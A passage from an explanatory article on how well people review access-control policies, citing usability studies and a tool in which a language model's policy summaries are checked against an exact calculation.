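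Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no detectable difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such rules were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. A director would probably do better than 45%, because reading the clinic's two conditions is easier than predicting every plan that a set of rules allows, but an inferred policy may contain dozens of rules.

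Reviewers do much better when they see what a policy permits than when they see its text. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, 41 software engineers and graduate students examined cloud policies. One policy contained several narrow statements and a broad one that allowed access to every storage folder. Participants also compared two policies that were worded differently but permitted exactly the same things.

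| Task | Correct from the policy text | Correct with a summary of effects |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Recognise that a rewrite added no access | 44% | 95% |
| Recognise that a rewrite removed no access | 39% | 93% |

Everyone worked from the text first and then repeated the same tasks with the summary, so practice explains some of the gain. The researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the scores to between 70% and 80%.

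The summary has to be accurate, though. The researchers' tool first calculates exactly which resources a policy allows access to, and a language model then simplifies the result. For 27 of 546 Amazon policies, the simplified version had little or no overlap with the exact one, even though the tool kept the best of five attempts. The tool compares each summary with the exact calculation and shows the exact version if the two differ too much. This safeguard is still sensible, although the model used, Claude Sonnet 4, is now old.

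Better displays don't always make reviews more accurate. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) lists difficulties of reviewing access that came up in interviews, including the number of permissions, human error and exceptional cases. In a study with 340 participants, a new interface made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Pointing reviewers to suspicious decisions seems to work better than asking them to read everything. In *Policy by Example* (Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues, 2017), eight security researchers made 1,230 decisions about which personal data their phones could send where. When they reread their decisions three months later, they found 16 errors. A program then flagged decisions that were inconsistent with the most similar ones and suggested the opposite answer, and the participants acknowledged another 80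 errors. Some participants may have just gone along with the suggestions, although one rejected all of them.

A program like this would also flag the clinic's emergency cases, because a doctor's access to an unassigned patient's record looks unusual among all the refusals. The clinic should therefore ask an open question, such as what the decision should have been and why, rather than propose a correction. It can also test its approver by adding a few deliberately faulty rules to the draft and counting how many the approver catches.
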